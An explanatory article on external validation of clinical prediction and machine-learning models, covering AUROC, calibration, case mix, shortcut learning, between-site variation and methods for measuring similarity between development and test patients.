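# External validation of clinical machine-learning models: what it shows about usefulness and what it leaves unknown about reasoning

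## What is external validation of a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has some condition now or will have some outcome later. External validation tests such a model on patients from a different place, period or care setting than the patients whose records its developers used to build it. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year, according to *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging their quality. Clinicians routinely use very few of them. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this to missing or unfair tests of how well the models predict.

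### Inputs and outputs

A diagnostic model estimates whether a condition is present. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) gives the full formula of one for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein that can travel to the lungs and kill. The inputs are eight yes-or-no facts: the patient is male, takes oral contraceptives, has cancer, has had recent surgery, has had no injury to the leg, has distended veins, has calves that differ in girth by 3 cm or more, and has an abnormal D-dimer (a blood test for fragments from broken-down clots). The model starts at −5.02 and adds a fixed number for each yes, from 0.42 for recent surgery to 2.43 for an abnormal D-dimer. If the total is *L*, the probability of a clot is 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

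A man with no leg injury, one swollen calf and an abnormal D-dimer has a total of −5.02 + 0.71 + 0.67 + 1.15 + 2.43 = −0.06, which gives a risk of about 49%. If his D-dimer had been normal, the total would have been −2.49 and the risk about 8%.

A prognostic model estimates what will happen later. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) work through an example that uses eight predictors to estimate the probability of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model's development data (the patient records or images that developers use to build a model) came from 2,188 patients in one part of the large GUSTO-I trial, of whom 135 died.

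Both of these are regression formulas. Machine-learning methods such as neural networks put far fewer restrictions on the form of the relation between inputs and outcome, and they can take an entire image or recording as input. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions a neural network that predicts atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, from an electrocardiogram showing a normal heartbeat. The output is still a probability, so the same statistical tests apply. But nobody can see how such a network uses its input by reading its parameters, as anyone can with the eight numbers of the thrombosis formula.

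### Development, internal validation and external validation

A model nearly always appears to perform better on the patients whose data were used to build it than on anyone else, because it has partly fitted chance patterns in their data. Collins and colleagues showed this with records of 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten variables of random noise. They then scored each model on its own development data using the AUROC (explained in the next part), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815. Models built on small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1, and their average score was far too high.

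Internal validation corrects for this overestimate by testing the model on patients from the same source as the development data. The crudest way is to hold back a random part of the records for testing. Collins and colleagues advise against this because it leaves less data for both building and testing the model. They also object to calling the held-back part "independent", since both parts come from the same source. In cross-validation, developers divide the records into five or ten groups, build the model on all but one, test it on the remaining group, and repeat until every group has served as the test. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the records and rebuild the model on each. They measure how much better each rebuilt model performs on its own sample than on the original records, then subtract the average difference from the original model's score.

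External validation needs patients from somewhere else, or from another time. De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, distinguish the main forms by what changes:

- **Temporal validation** uses later patients at the same hospital or practice. It matters to staff who want to know whether a model still works after treatments and patients have changed.
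- **Geographic validation** uses patients at another hospital, or in another region or country.
- **Setting-based validation**, which many authors call domain validation, moves the model to a different clinical context: from hospital to nursing home, from emergency to surgical patients, from adults to children.

*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* points out that external validation is a stronger test the more the new patients differ from those used to develop the model.

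Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, class temporal validation as internal because they mean splitting one dataset by date of enrolment. In computer science, "validation data" usually means records that developers use to tune a model before testing it. Published studies are often unclear too. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to report an external validation. About 19% only discussed external validation as future work, and another 26% described its purpose vaguely.

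Every form of external validation tests a fixed model. Researchers apply the formula or program exactly as its developers left it and compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. Refitting instead means estimating the model's numbers afresh from the new data. Debray and colleagues refitted the thrombosis formula in three other groups of patients. In one group, the weight for an abnormal D-dimer rose from 2.43 to 3.95 and the weight for cancer fell from 0.50 to slightly below zero, though with wide margins of error. Refitting helps researchers learn how similarly the predictors behave in different groups, but it does not test whether doctors can trust the original formula's risks. It also produces a new model, which, like any other, may look more accurate on the data used to develop it than on new patients.

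Researchers may well update a model after a disappointing validation. Efthimiou and colleagues describe ways to do this, from shifting all the predicted risks up or down (recalibration) to re-estimating some of the weights or adding predictors. Researchers then need to test the updated model.

One popular design falls between internal and external validation. The developers of ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, had records from nine regions of the UK. They built a model on eight regions, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until each region had been left out once. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, which is reassuring. But each round tested a temporary model, not the final one built on all nine regions, so the result is evidence about the procedure for building the model. Alpers and Westphal ask researchers to specify whether they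 are evaluating a single fixed model or the procedure that produces models.

### Ranking patients and getting the risks right

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who have the outcome than to patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which medical statisticians also call the c statistic. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it.

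Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, about 20 in every 100 of them have the outcome.

A model can have perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Suppose ten patients come to a clinic, two of them have a disease, and we know the correct risk for each patient. The model predicts twice the correct risk for every patient.

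| Patient | Correct risk | Model's risk | Has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 90% | yes |
| B | 40% | 80% | yes |
| C | 25% | 50% | no |
| D | 20% | 40% | no |
| E | 20% | 40% | no |
| F | 15% | 30% | no |
| G | 15% | 30% | no |
| H | 10% | 20% | no |
| I | 5% | 10% | no |
| J | 5% | 10% | no |

The sick patient has the higher predicted risk in all 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUROC is 16/16, or 1. But the model's risks add up to four expected cases, and there are only two. If doctors treat everyone whose risk is 30% or more, they will treat seven people using the model's risks, instead of only A and B using the correct risks.

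Doubling every predicted risk doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided all its risks by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery. In an external validation on 894 women, the real ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 but underestimated the risks, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

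In real data, nobody can observe a patient's correct risk, only whether the outcome occurred, and ten patients are far too few to judge calibration. Researchers compare predictions with outcomes across hundreds or thousands of patients, preferably as a curve over the full range of risks, because predictions can be right on average but wrong at particular levels of risk. When Riley and colleagues tested the heart-attack model on the 38,642 remaining patients of the GUSTO-I trial, its AUROC was 0.81 and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. The curve showed that predicted risks up to 15% were about right, but above 20% the model overestimated the risk of death, and doctors are most likely to hesitate over patients in that range.

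### Reproducibility and transportability

A model is reproducible if it performs well in new patients very similar to the development patients, and transportable if it performs well in patients from a different but related population. Internal validation can test only reproducibility. External validation does not always test transportability, although some textbook definitions come close to equating the two. For example, one of the three groups in which the thrombosis formula was tested came from primary care, like the development patients, and closely resembled them in case mix (the spread of patient characteristics and severity of disease). Debray and colleagues concluded that good results in this group showed little more than reproducibility. Another group came from secondary care and had a different spread of characteristics, so they counted good results there as evidence of transportability.

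Both tests were external and differ only in degree. Knowing that the hospital changed is not enough to place a study on the scale. The heart-attack validation was large, but it probably belongs nearer the reproducibility end because its patients had entered the same trial as the development patients.

### Predicting well, helping patients and reasoning correctly

A high AUROC and good calibration at a second hospital are direct evidence that the model predicts well for patients like those tested. Readers often take the same result to show that using the model helps patients, or that the model reasons correctly. The word "validated" encourages this reading, and Collins and colleagues warn that people may wrongly take the word to mean that the model is approved for clinical use.

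Whether a model helps patients depends on what doctors do with its predictions and on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless treatment. AUROC and calibration measure neither. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that good discrimination and calibration alone do not show that a model is fit to guide surgery. They recommend also reporting a measure such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after a hospital adopts it while the decisions it prompts leave patients worse off.

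The claim about reasoning concerns the model's mechanism, meaning the features it responds to and how it combines them to reach its output. The thrombosis formula's mechanism is its list of eight weights, but researchers have to discover the mechanism of a neural network that reads X-rays. Here, a model reasons correctly if it reaches its predictions from evidence that bears on the condition, through relations that hold in the intended use. This does not imply human-like thought, and the evidence does not have to be a cause of the disease. For example, an abnormal D-dimer does not cause a clot, but it is a trace that clots leave in the blood, and it is available when the doctor needs to decide.

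A shortcut is a cue that tracks the outcome in the available data but is not the evidence the model is meant to use. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The drain is visible on many X-rays of collapsed lungs, so a model can score well by finding the tube. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, add scanner artefacts, hospital workflows and patients' demographics to the possible sources. Definitions differ on whether a rule must fail somewhere to count as a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, include only rules that do well on standard tests and then fail under more demanding conditions. Under the broader definition, whether the model fails depends on whether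 the cue still accompanies the disease in the next set of patients.

Suppose that a model for detecting collapsed lung relies mostly on the chest drain, and that a second hospital also takes many of its X-rays after treatment has begun. The AUROC there will be high, and the model will rank that mix of patients well. But the ranking is of little use, because the doctors who put in the drain had already made the diagnosis. By contrast, even if the model in the ten-patient table ranks patients on sound evidence, using it would still send seven people for a treatment that only two of them need.

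## What does a good external validation result show?

A good external validation result shows that a model predicted accurately for a particular group of patients in a particular place and period. It is much harder to tell how well the model would predict for other patients.

### Errors that internal validation misses

Proper internal validation corrects for chance patterns in the development data, but developers don't always do it. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers can split their records at random, get a poor result, and keep splitting until they get a good one. A lucky split doesn't make the model perform better on another team's patients.

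Even perfect internal validation cannot show that a pattern the model relies on is specific to one hospital. If the pattern runs through all of that hospital's records, it is in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it, so relying on it improves the test result. Showing that the pattern is local requires data from patients elsewhere.

In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) describe a model with this problem. They used a database called MIMIC-III to predict the blood pressure of intensive-care patients from other facts in their records. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in blood pressure that the model explains, where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. For systolic pressure, the model scored 0.248 on MIMIC-III and −0.024 on 1,060 patients from a second database, eICU. Some of the model's inputs were missing from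 eICU, so Azam and Singh built another version from 16 measurements that both databases contained. It scored lower on both, at 0.214 and −0.115. Recalibrating the predictions helped little, but they fitted the correction to MIMIC-III patients, so this was a weak test of whether recalibrating on eICU patients would help. The model was mediocre even on MIMIC-III, but nothing in those results suggested that it would be useless on eICU.

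External validation can also catch errors in models that doctors already trust. The Framingham score estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence once recommended it. Collins and Altman tested it on independent data and found that it overestimated the risk for men of all ages. At the treatment thresholds then in use, the score had no net benefit.

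### The right patients, and enough of them

An external validation estimates performance in whatever population the test patients represent. Riley and colleagues therefore ask researchers to aim for target validity, which means testing the model in the same kind of patients and setting in which doctors will use it. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, is restricted to people aged 40 to 69, so good results there don't show whether a model works for a patient of 35 or 80. The timing has to match too. If surgeons will use a model before an operation, the test must not include measurements taken during the operation. Riley and colleagues say that most external validations use conveniently available data, which often cover only one narrow setting.

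The test also needs enough patients. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. If 2% of patients die, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients in total. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, explain how to calculate the number for a particular study instead.

Two of Riley's examples show how a larger sample makes estimates more precise. In the heart-attack validation, with 38,642 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.80 to 0.82. A breast cancer model tested on 686 patients had an AUROC of 0.71 for recurrence within five years, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.76. This difference in precision matters more for calibration. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are not extreme enough.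 The heart-attack model's slope was 0.72, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.75, so its predictions were clearly too extreme. The breast cancer model's interval ran from 0.88 to 1.33, so its predictions could have been too extreme, not extreme enough or about right, even though the study had 299 recurrences and easily met the rule of thumb.

The interval of 0.80 to 0.82 is narrow, but it only accounts for chance differences in which patients were included in the test. If researchers drew another 38,642 patients from the same population, the AUROC would very probably be close to 0.81 again. At a hospital with different patients, equipment or practices, it could fall outside the interval.

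### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that researchers should stop calling models "externally valid". They regard a single external validation as evidence of how a model performed in one place at one time, and they give three reasons to expect different results elsewhere.

Patients differ between hospitals, even when the admission criteria are the same. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, the average age of patients at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% at the others. Every diagnostic model in the study had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres.

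The AUROC also tends to fall when patients are more alike, because their risks are closer together and harder to rank. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model's formula. One study tested 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials, which often admit a narrow range of patients. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patient characteristics, it rose to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the trial patients being more alike.

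Measurements vary as well. The Wells score, which doctors use to judge the chance of a clot in the lungs, includes the doctor's opinion on whether any other diagnosis is less likely than a clot. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, doctors' agreement on this item was only 0.50. Even factual items can be recorded inconsistently. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. When researchers asked the clinicians why, they found that some had inquired more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

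Better measurements can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose nurses at the development hospital measured blood pressure carelessly. The noise would hide part of its relation to the outcome, so the model would give too little weight to accurate readings from a hospital with careful nurses.

The third reason is that patients and measurements change over time. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In 2001, at the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The model went from predicting about a third more deaths than occurred to predicting nearly three times as many as occurred. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. Between 2003 and 2012, models of kidney injury in US veterans'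 hospitals also increasingly overestimated risk, while their AUROC stayed around 0.75.

These cases give strong reason not to declare a model validated once its AUROC passes 0.7 or 0.8, a common habit that Van Calster and colleagues criticise. EuroSCORE would have passed the 0.7 threshold throughout the decade.

Taken literally, the claim that no model is ever validated would apply to every finding in medicine, because nobody can guarantee that a finding will hold at the next hospital. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) point out in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that the results of randomised trials may not carry over to other patients either, and doctors sensibly rely on trials anyway. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from dozens of varied sites would be important and reassuring. The useful part of their argument is their demand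 to measure how much performance varies.

### How far accuracy moves between sites

The best estimate of how much a model's AUROC varies between settings comes from a registry of published models for predicting the course of cardiovascular disease, kept at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 469 of these models, which had 1,603 external validations in total. They assumed that each model has a true AUROC in every setting, and that these values vary around the model's average with standard deviation τ (tau). They then separated this variation from the sampling error of each study.

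Half of the models had two validations or fewer, which is too few to estimate τ for a single model, so the researchers estimated how τ is distributed across all 469 models. The mean τ was 0.055.

A simplified calculation shows what this implies. Suppose that τ is 0.05, that the true AUROCs follow a normal distribution, and that every validation is so large that sampling error is negligible. After *n* validations, the AUROC at a new site has a 95% chance of falling within

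1.96 × τ × √(1 + 1/*n*)

of the average so far. The 1 under the root reflects how far the new site may lie from the model's true average, and 1/*n* reflects the remaining uncertainty about that average. For a model that has averaged 0.80, the ranges are as follows.

| Validations so far | Likely AUROC at a new site |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 to 0.90 |

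Further validations narrow the range a little, then stop helping. A hospital that wants to know whether it will get 0.70 or 0.90 has to test the model on its own patients, as van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend.

The registry covers only cardiovascular prognosis, so its numbers may not apply to other models, such as neural networks that read X-rays. Collins and colleagues also suspect that researchers mostly publish favourable validations, so the registry's results may be better than is typical.

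Calibration usually varies more than the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that predicts death from covid-19, which researchers tested in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, with a likely range of 0.63 to 0.87 in a new group. The likely range for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occur at one hospital and only about half as many as occur at another.

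Reviews that pool many different models also report wide ranges. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), found an average AUROC of 0.913. The confidence interval for that average was 0.887 to 0.933, but the likely range in a new setting was 0.660 to 0.983. Part of that spread exists because some models are better than others, so it is weaker evidence of how one model's performance changes in a new setting.

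*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) tested a model that sorts pregnant women by their risk of complications. The model had an AUROC of 0.964 on the Asian benchmark data used to develop it and 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Many researchers would still call 0.865 good, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points, which makes the predicted risks hard to use as they stand. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, with an interval from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model may have done no better than chance for them. Performance also depended heavily on where the training data came from. A version trained on one public dataset had an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while a version trained on another had 0.816.

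The second model predicts delirium, a state of acute confusion, in older hospital patients. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York developed it partly from clinicians' written notes, then ran it without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second. The patients at Morningside were older and differed in race, diagnosis and rates of dementia, so this tested whether the model would work on a different population.

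The validation was also a fairly easy test, because the two hospitals belong to the same health system. The way delirium was detected may also have raised the AUROC. Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes* (2025) explains that the model alerts a specially trained team, who then assess the patient. If the same thing happened at Morningside, staff looked hardest for delirium in the patients the model had flagged, and some cases in unflagged patients may have gone unrecorded. Even so, only about one in four flagged patients at Morningside had delirium.

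*From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, gives a stronger example of accuracy that persists across settings. It describes ultrasound models trained on 17,119 images from 20 centres in eight countries. The models performed well across centres, scanners and patient ages, and outperformed expert examiners. The variety in the training images probably helped.

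### Does every model need an external validation?

Many models are never externally validated. Of 1,063 studies in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), 45% had internal validation only. Fewer than 5% combined an external or later-period test with prospective data, meaning researchers planned the study before the outcomes occurred. In *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that 12 of 29 studies reported an external AUROC, and they judged no model ready for routine use.

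In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) fear that the field will fill up with unverified claims. They want the bodies that write clinical guidelines to insist on external validation and on studies of patient outcomes. They also suggest that researchers with small datasets test an existing model before building a new one. One of their examples is PHREND, certified software that helps choose the next drug for a patient with multiple sclerosis. It is already in use, although to their knowledge it has had only limited external validation. Mansmann, Ön and their co-workers applied the same modelling strategy to French data and got similar results. This is encouraging for the strategy, but it doesn't test the predictions that PHREND gives German doctors.

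Some journals have responded to the shortage by refusing papers on new models that lack an external validation. Both Collins and colleagues and Van Calster and colleagues oppose this rule because it tempts developers to use a small or unsuitable dataset, or to report only a site where the model performed well. Collins and colleagues think an immediate external test may be unnecessary if the development data are large and already represent the intended patients, and the internal validation is sound. Steyerberg goes further in *Validation in prediction research*, writing that "independent validation should be abolished". He would rely on cross-validation and bootstrapping in small samples and measure how performance varies across settings in large ones.

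Futoma and colleagues offer a thought experiment. Hospital A, a large specialist centre, builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results, because the model had implicitly relied on A's programme to control antibiotic use, which B lacks. Hospital A should clearly keep using the model, since it works for A's patients.

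One external validation may be unnecessary for a hospital using its own model, and far too little for a company selling a model to hundreds of hospitals. The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Van Calster co-wrote the paper by Collins and colleagues, which asks for a separate validation in each population where doctors intend to use a model. They reject the token test that a developer runs to satisfy a journal editor and then treats as permission to put the model into practice.

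### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose that every hospital using a model test it routinely. The hospital first tries the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording predictions for current patients without showing them to doctors, and staff later compare the predictions with what happened. Engineers use these data to adjust the model to the hospital. After the model goes live, the hospital repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use.

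Youssef and colleagues' main argument is that many models take in facts about how a hospital works as well as facts about the patient's body, so those models shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. If a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. Companies have also begun to adapt models to individual hospitals. After criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model's local performance, for example, its developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

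The spread in the Tufts registry is a very strong reason to test a model locally before using it. The case for replacing external validation with local testing is weaker, because the first local test of an unchanged model from elsewhere is itself an external validation under the usual definition. A hospital also needs results from other places to decide which models are worth trying.

Many hospitals would also struggle to do the work. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that, of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, 61% check accuracy locally and 44% check for bias, with higher rates in well-resourced health systems than in rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. A small hospital with 5,000 suitable patients a year and an outcome that affects 2% of them also needs one to two years to collect the 100 to 200 cases in the rule of thumb, and by then its patients or treatments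 may have changed.

Each adjusted version of a model needs its own test, and Futoma and colleagues note that models which keep updating themselves pose enormous problems for regulators. Once doctors act on a model's predictions, they also change the data used to test it. If the model correctly warns that patients are in danger and doctors save them, the records will show high predicted risks and few deaths. Retraining the model on those records could teach it that such patients are at low risk. Running the model in silent mode, with its predictions hidden from doctors, avoids this problem only until the model goes live.

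In the example of the two hospitals, the model's failure at hospital B also led people to discover that it depended on hospital A's antibiotic programme. With local testing alone, hospital A could have got good results every month, and staff would have found out about the dependence only when the programme changed and the predictions went wrong.

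## How does similarity between training and test patients inflate apparent reliability?

A good result on patients who closely resemble the development patients shows only that a model is reproducible. If those patients came from another hospital, researchers may report the result as evidence of transportability, and readers may then expect the model to work in untested settings. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) recommends that researchers consider how similar the test data are to the training data, because good performance on more varied data is better evidence that a model is robust.

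How similar the test patients are to one another also matters. When researchers tested cardiovascular models on trial patients, the AUROC fell partly because those patients were more alike.

### How case mix changes the AUROC

Suppose a model's predicted risks are exactly right, and researchers test it on 200 patients at each of two hospitals. At hospital 1, half the patients have a 10% risk of a disease and half have a 90% risk. At hospital 2, the risks are 30% and 70%. At both hospitals, 100 patients turn out to have the disease and 100 do not, so each hospital has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. A pair with equal predicted risks counts as half a correctly ranked pair in the AUROC.

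| | Hospital 1 (10% and 90%) | Hospital 2 (30% and 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients, sick / healthy | 90 / 10 | 70 / 30 |
| Low-risk patients, sick / healthy | 10 / 90 | 30 / 70 |
| Pairs in the right order | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 70 × 70 = 4,900 |
| Tied pairs | 2 × 90 × 10 = 1,800 | 2 × 70 × 30 = 4,200 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 10 × 10 = 100 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| AUROC | (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90 | (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70 |

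The model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, and nobody could rank the patients at hospital 2 better with the same information. If researchers had developed the model at hospital 2 and tested it at hospital 1, they would have seen the AUROC rise from 0.70 to 0.90 and might have thought the model was unusually robust.

Varied patients can also hide a fault in a model, because AUROC tends to rise when patients differ more. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with a single predictor. In the development patients, the predictor had a standard deviation of 1 and a correct weight of 3, and the model's AUROC was 0.92. They then tested the model on patients for whom the same weight was correct but the standard deviation was only 0.75. The AUROC fell to 0.88 because these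 patients differed less.

They then tested it on patients for whom the standard deviation was 1.5 and the correct weight was 2. The model's weight of 3 was much too large, which made its predicted risks too extreme, but the AUROC was still 0.92 because the wider spread of patients exactly offset the weaker predictor (1.5 × 2 = 1 × 3). Judged by AUROC alone, the model would have seemed to transfer perfectly.

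Researchers can separate the two causes by calculating the AUROC that the model would have in the test group if all its predicted risks were correct. They simulate an outcome for each patient, using the patient's predicted risk as the probability, repeat this at least 100 times, and calculate the AUROC from the simulated outcomes. This is the model-based c statistic, called the "expected AUROC" here. When the weight was wrong, the expected AUROC was 0.96, so the model's actual AUROC of 0.92 was a real shortfall. In the group with the narrow spread, the expected AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, almost exactly the model's actual AUROC.

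Nieboer and colleagues also tried this on real patients, using one trial of traumatic brain injury to develop a model that predicts death within six months from age, motor response and pupil reaction. Its AUROC was 0.71 in that trial and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of these, the AUROC was 0.68 and the expected AUROC was 0.69, so the model did about as well as it could with those patients. In another, the AUROC was 0.72, slightly better than in development, but the expected AUROC was 0.77. The patients in that study were more varied, and the model's weights suited them less well.

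### The membership model

The expected AUROC corrects for how varied the test patients are, but it does not measure how much they resemble the development patients. Debray and colleagues propose measuring this with a membership model:

1. Combine the development and validation patients in one dataset.
2. Label each patient by the group they came from.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the patient's predictors and outcome.
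4. Calculate the AUROC of this regression.

An AUROC close to 0.5 means that the regression can hardly distinguish the two groups, so they are similar, while an AUROC close to 1 means that they are very different. A high value therefore means that the validation tested transportability, whether or not the clinical model performed well.

For the thrombosis formula, the membership model had an AUROC of 0.56 in the first validation group, 0.71 in the second and 0.68 in the third. The second group came from primary care, like the development patients, but was slightly easier to tell apart from them than the third group, which came from secondary care. The type of care was therefore a poor guide to similarity. In the second group, 46% had an abnormal D-dimer and none took oral contraceptives, compared with 69% and 10% of the development patients.

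Debray and colleagues also compare the formula's totals before it converts them to probabilities. In the first group, the totals had almost the same average and spread as in the development patients. In the other two groups they were more spread out, which can make a test on different patients easier, so the formula's AUROC should rise there if its weights still held.

### One model in fourteen groups of patients

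De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used membership models and expected AUROCs together in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*. They had records of 11,931 patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, taken from 14 trials and hospital registries. The model uses six facts, including age, condition on admission and aneurysm size, to predict whether a patient will die or be left severely disabled. They left out one study at a time for testing, as the developers of ISARIC 4C had done with regions.

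Internal validation gave an AUROC of 0.77. The average over the 14 tests was 0.74, but the results ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.84. A team with only one of these datasets could have published any of those results as its external validation, depending on which one it had. The table lists six of the 14 studies, from most to least similar to the rest.

| Study left out | Patients | Membership AUROC | Expected AUROC | Actual AUROC |
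|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH 1 and 2 | 1,484 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Leeds | 117 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| ISAT | 2,143 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SHOP | 1,500 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| IMASH | 327 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| HHU | 60 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Similarity to the training patients was a poor guide to how well the model would do. The Leeds patients were the second most similar of the 14 groups, but the model did badly on them. It did well on the SHOP patients, who were less similar. It also did reasonably well on the HHU patients, who were very different, although 60 patients are too few to be sure.

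The Leeds result is weak evidence for De Winkel and colleagues' view that the model generalises poorly even to similar patients. With only 117 patients, the confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.52 to 0.79, so the true value could easily be as high as the 0.76 expected. The Leeds records also lacked three of the six predictors, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates based on the whole collection of studies. This may have made the predictions worse, and it may also have made the Leeds patients look more like the other patients than they were.

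The ISAT result is easier to explain because the trial excluded about 90% of the patients it screened, and those who remained had similar, mostly good prospects. The expected AUROC was therefore only 0.70, and the model came close to it.

In IMASH the model had an AUROC of 0.52, when 0.78 was expected. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the gap to case mix, but this seems to be a mistake, because the expected AUROC is calculated from the IMASH patients and already allows for their case mix. By Nieboer and colleagues' reasoning, the gap means that the model's weights did not suit these patients, or that something was wrong with the data. The calibration slope supports this, since it was 0.10 instead of 1, meaning that patients with very different predicted risks had nearly the same outcomes.

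### The Degree of Correspondence

Logistic regression can miss differences that lie in unusual combinations of characteristics. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Being External*, use a score called the Degree of Correspondence, which makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every two patients in the training data, using all their recorded characteristics.
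2. For each test patient, find the most similar training patient, and put the test patient in that patient's place.
3. Measure all the distances again and calculate how much their distribution has changed.
4. Reshuffle the data many times to find out how often chance alone produces a change at least as large.

The score is the proportion found in the last step. A score near 0 means that swapping in the test patients changed the data far more than chance would, so the two groups are different, while a score near 1 means that the swap made no noticeable difference. Cabitza and colleagues advise readers to be wary of a validation with a score above 0.6, and to trust good performance more if the score is below 0.4. Since the score is a p-value, it can also depend on the number of patients, so a small test set may look similar only because it has too few people to reveal a difference.

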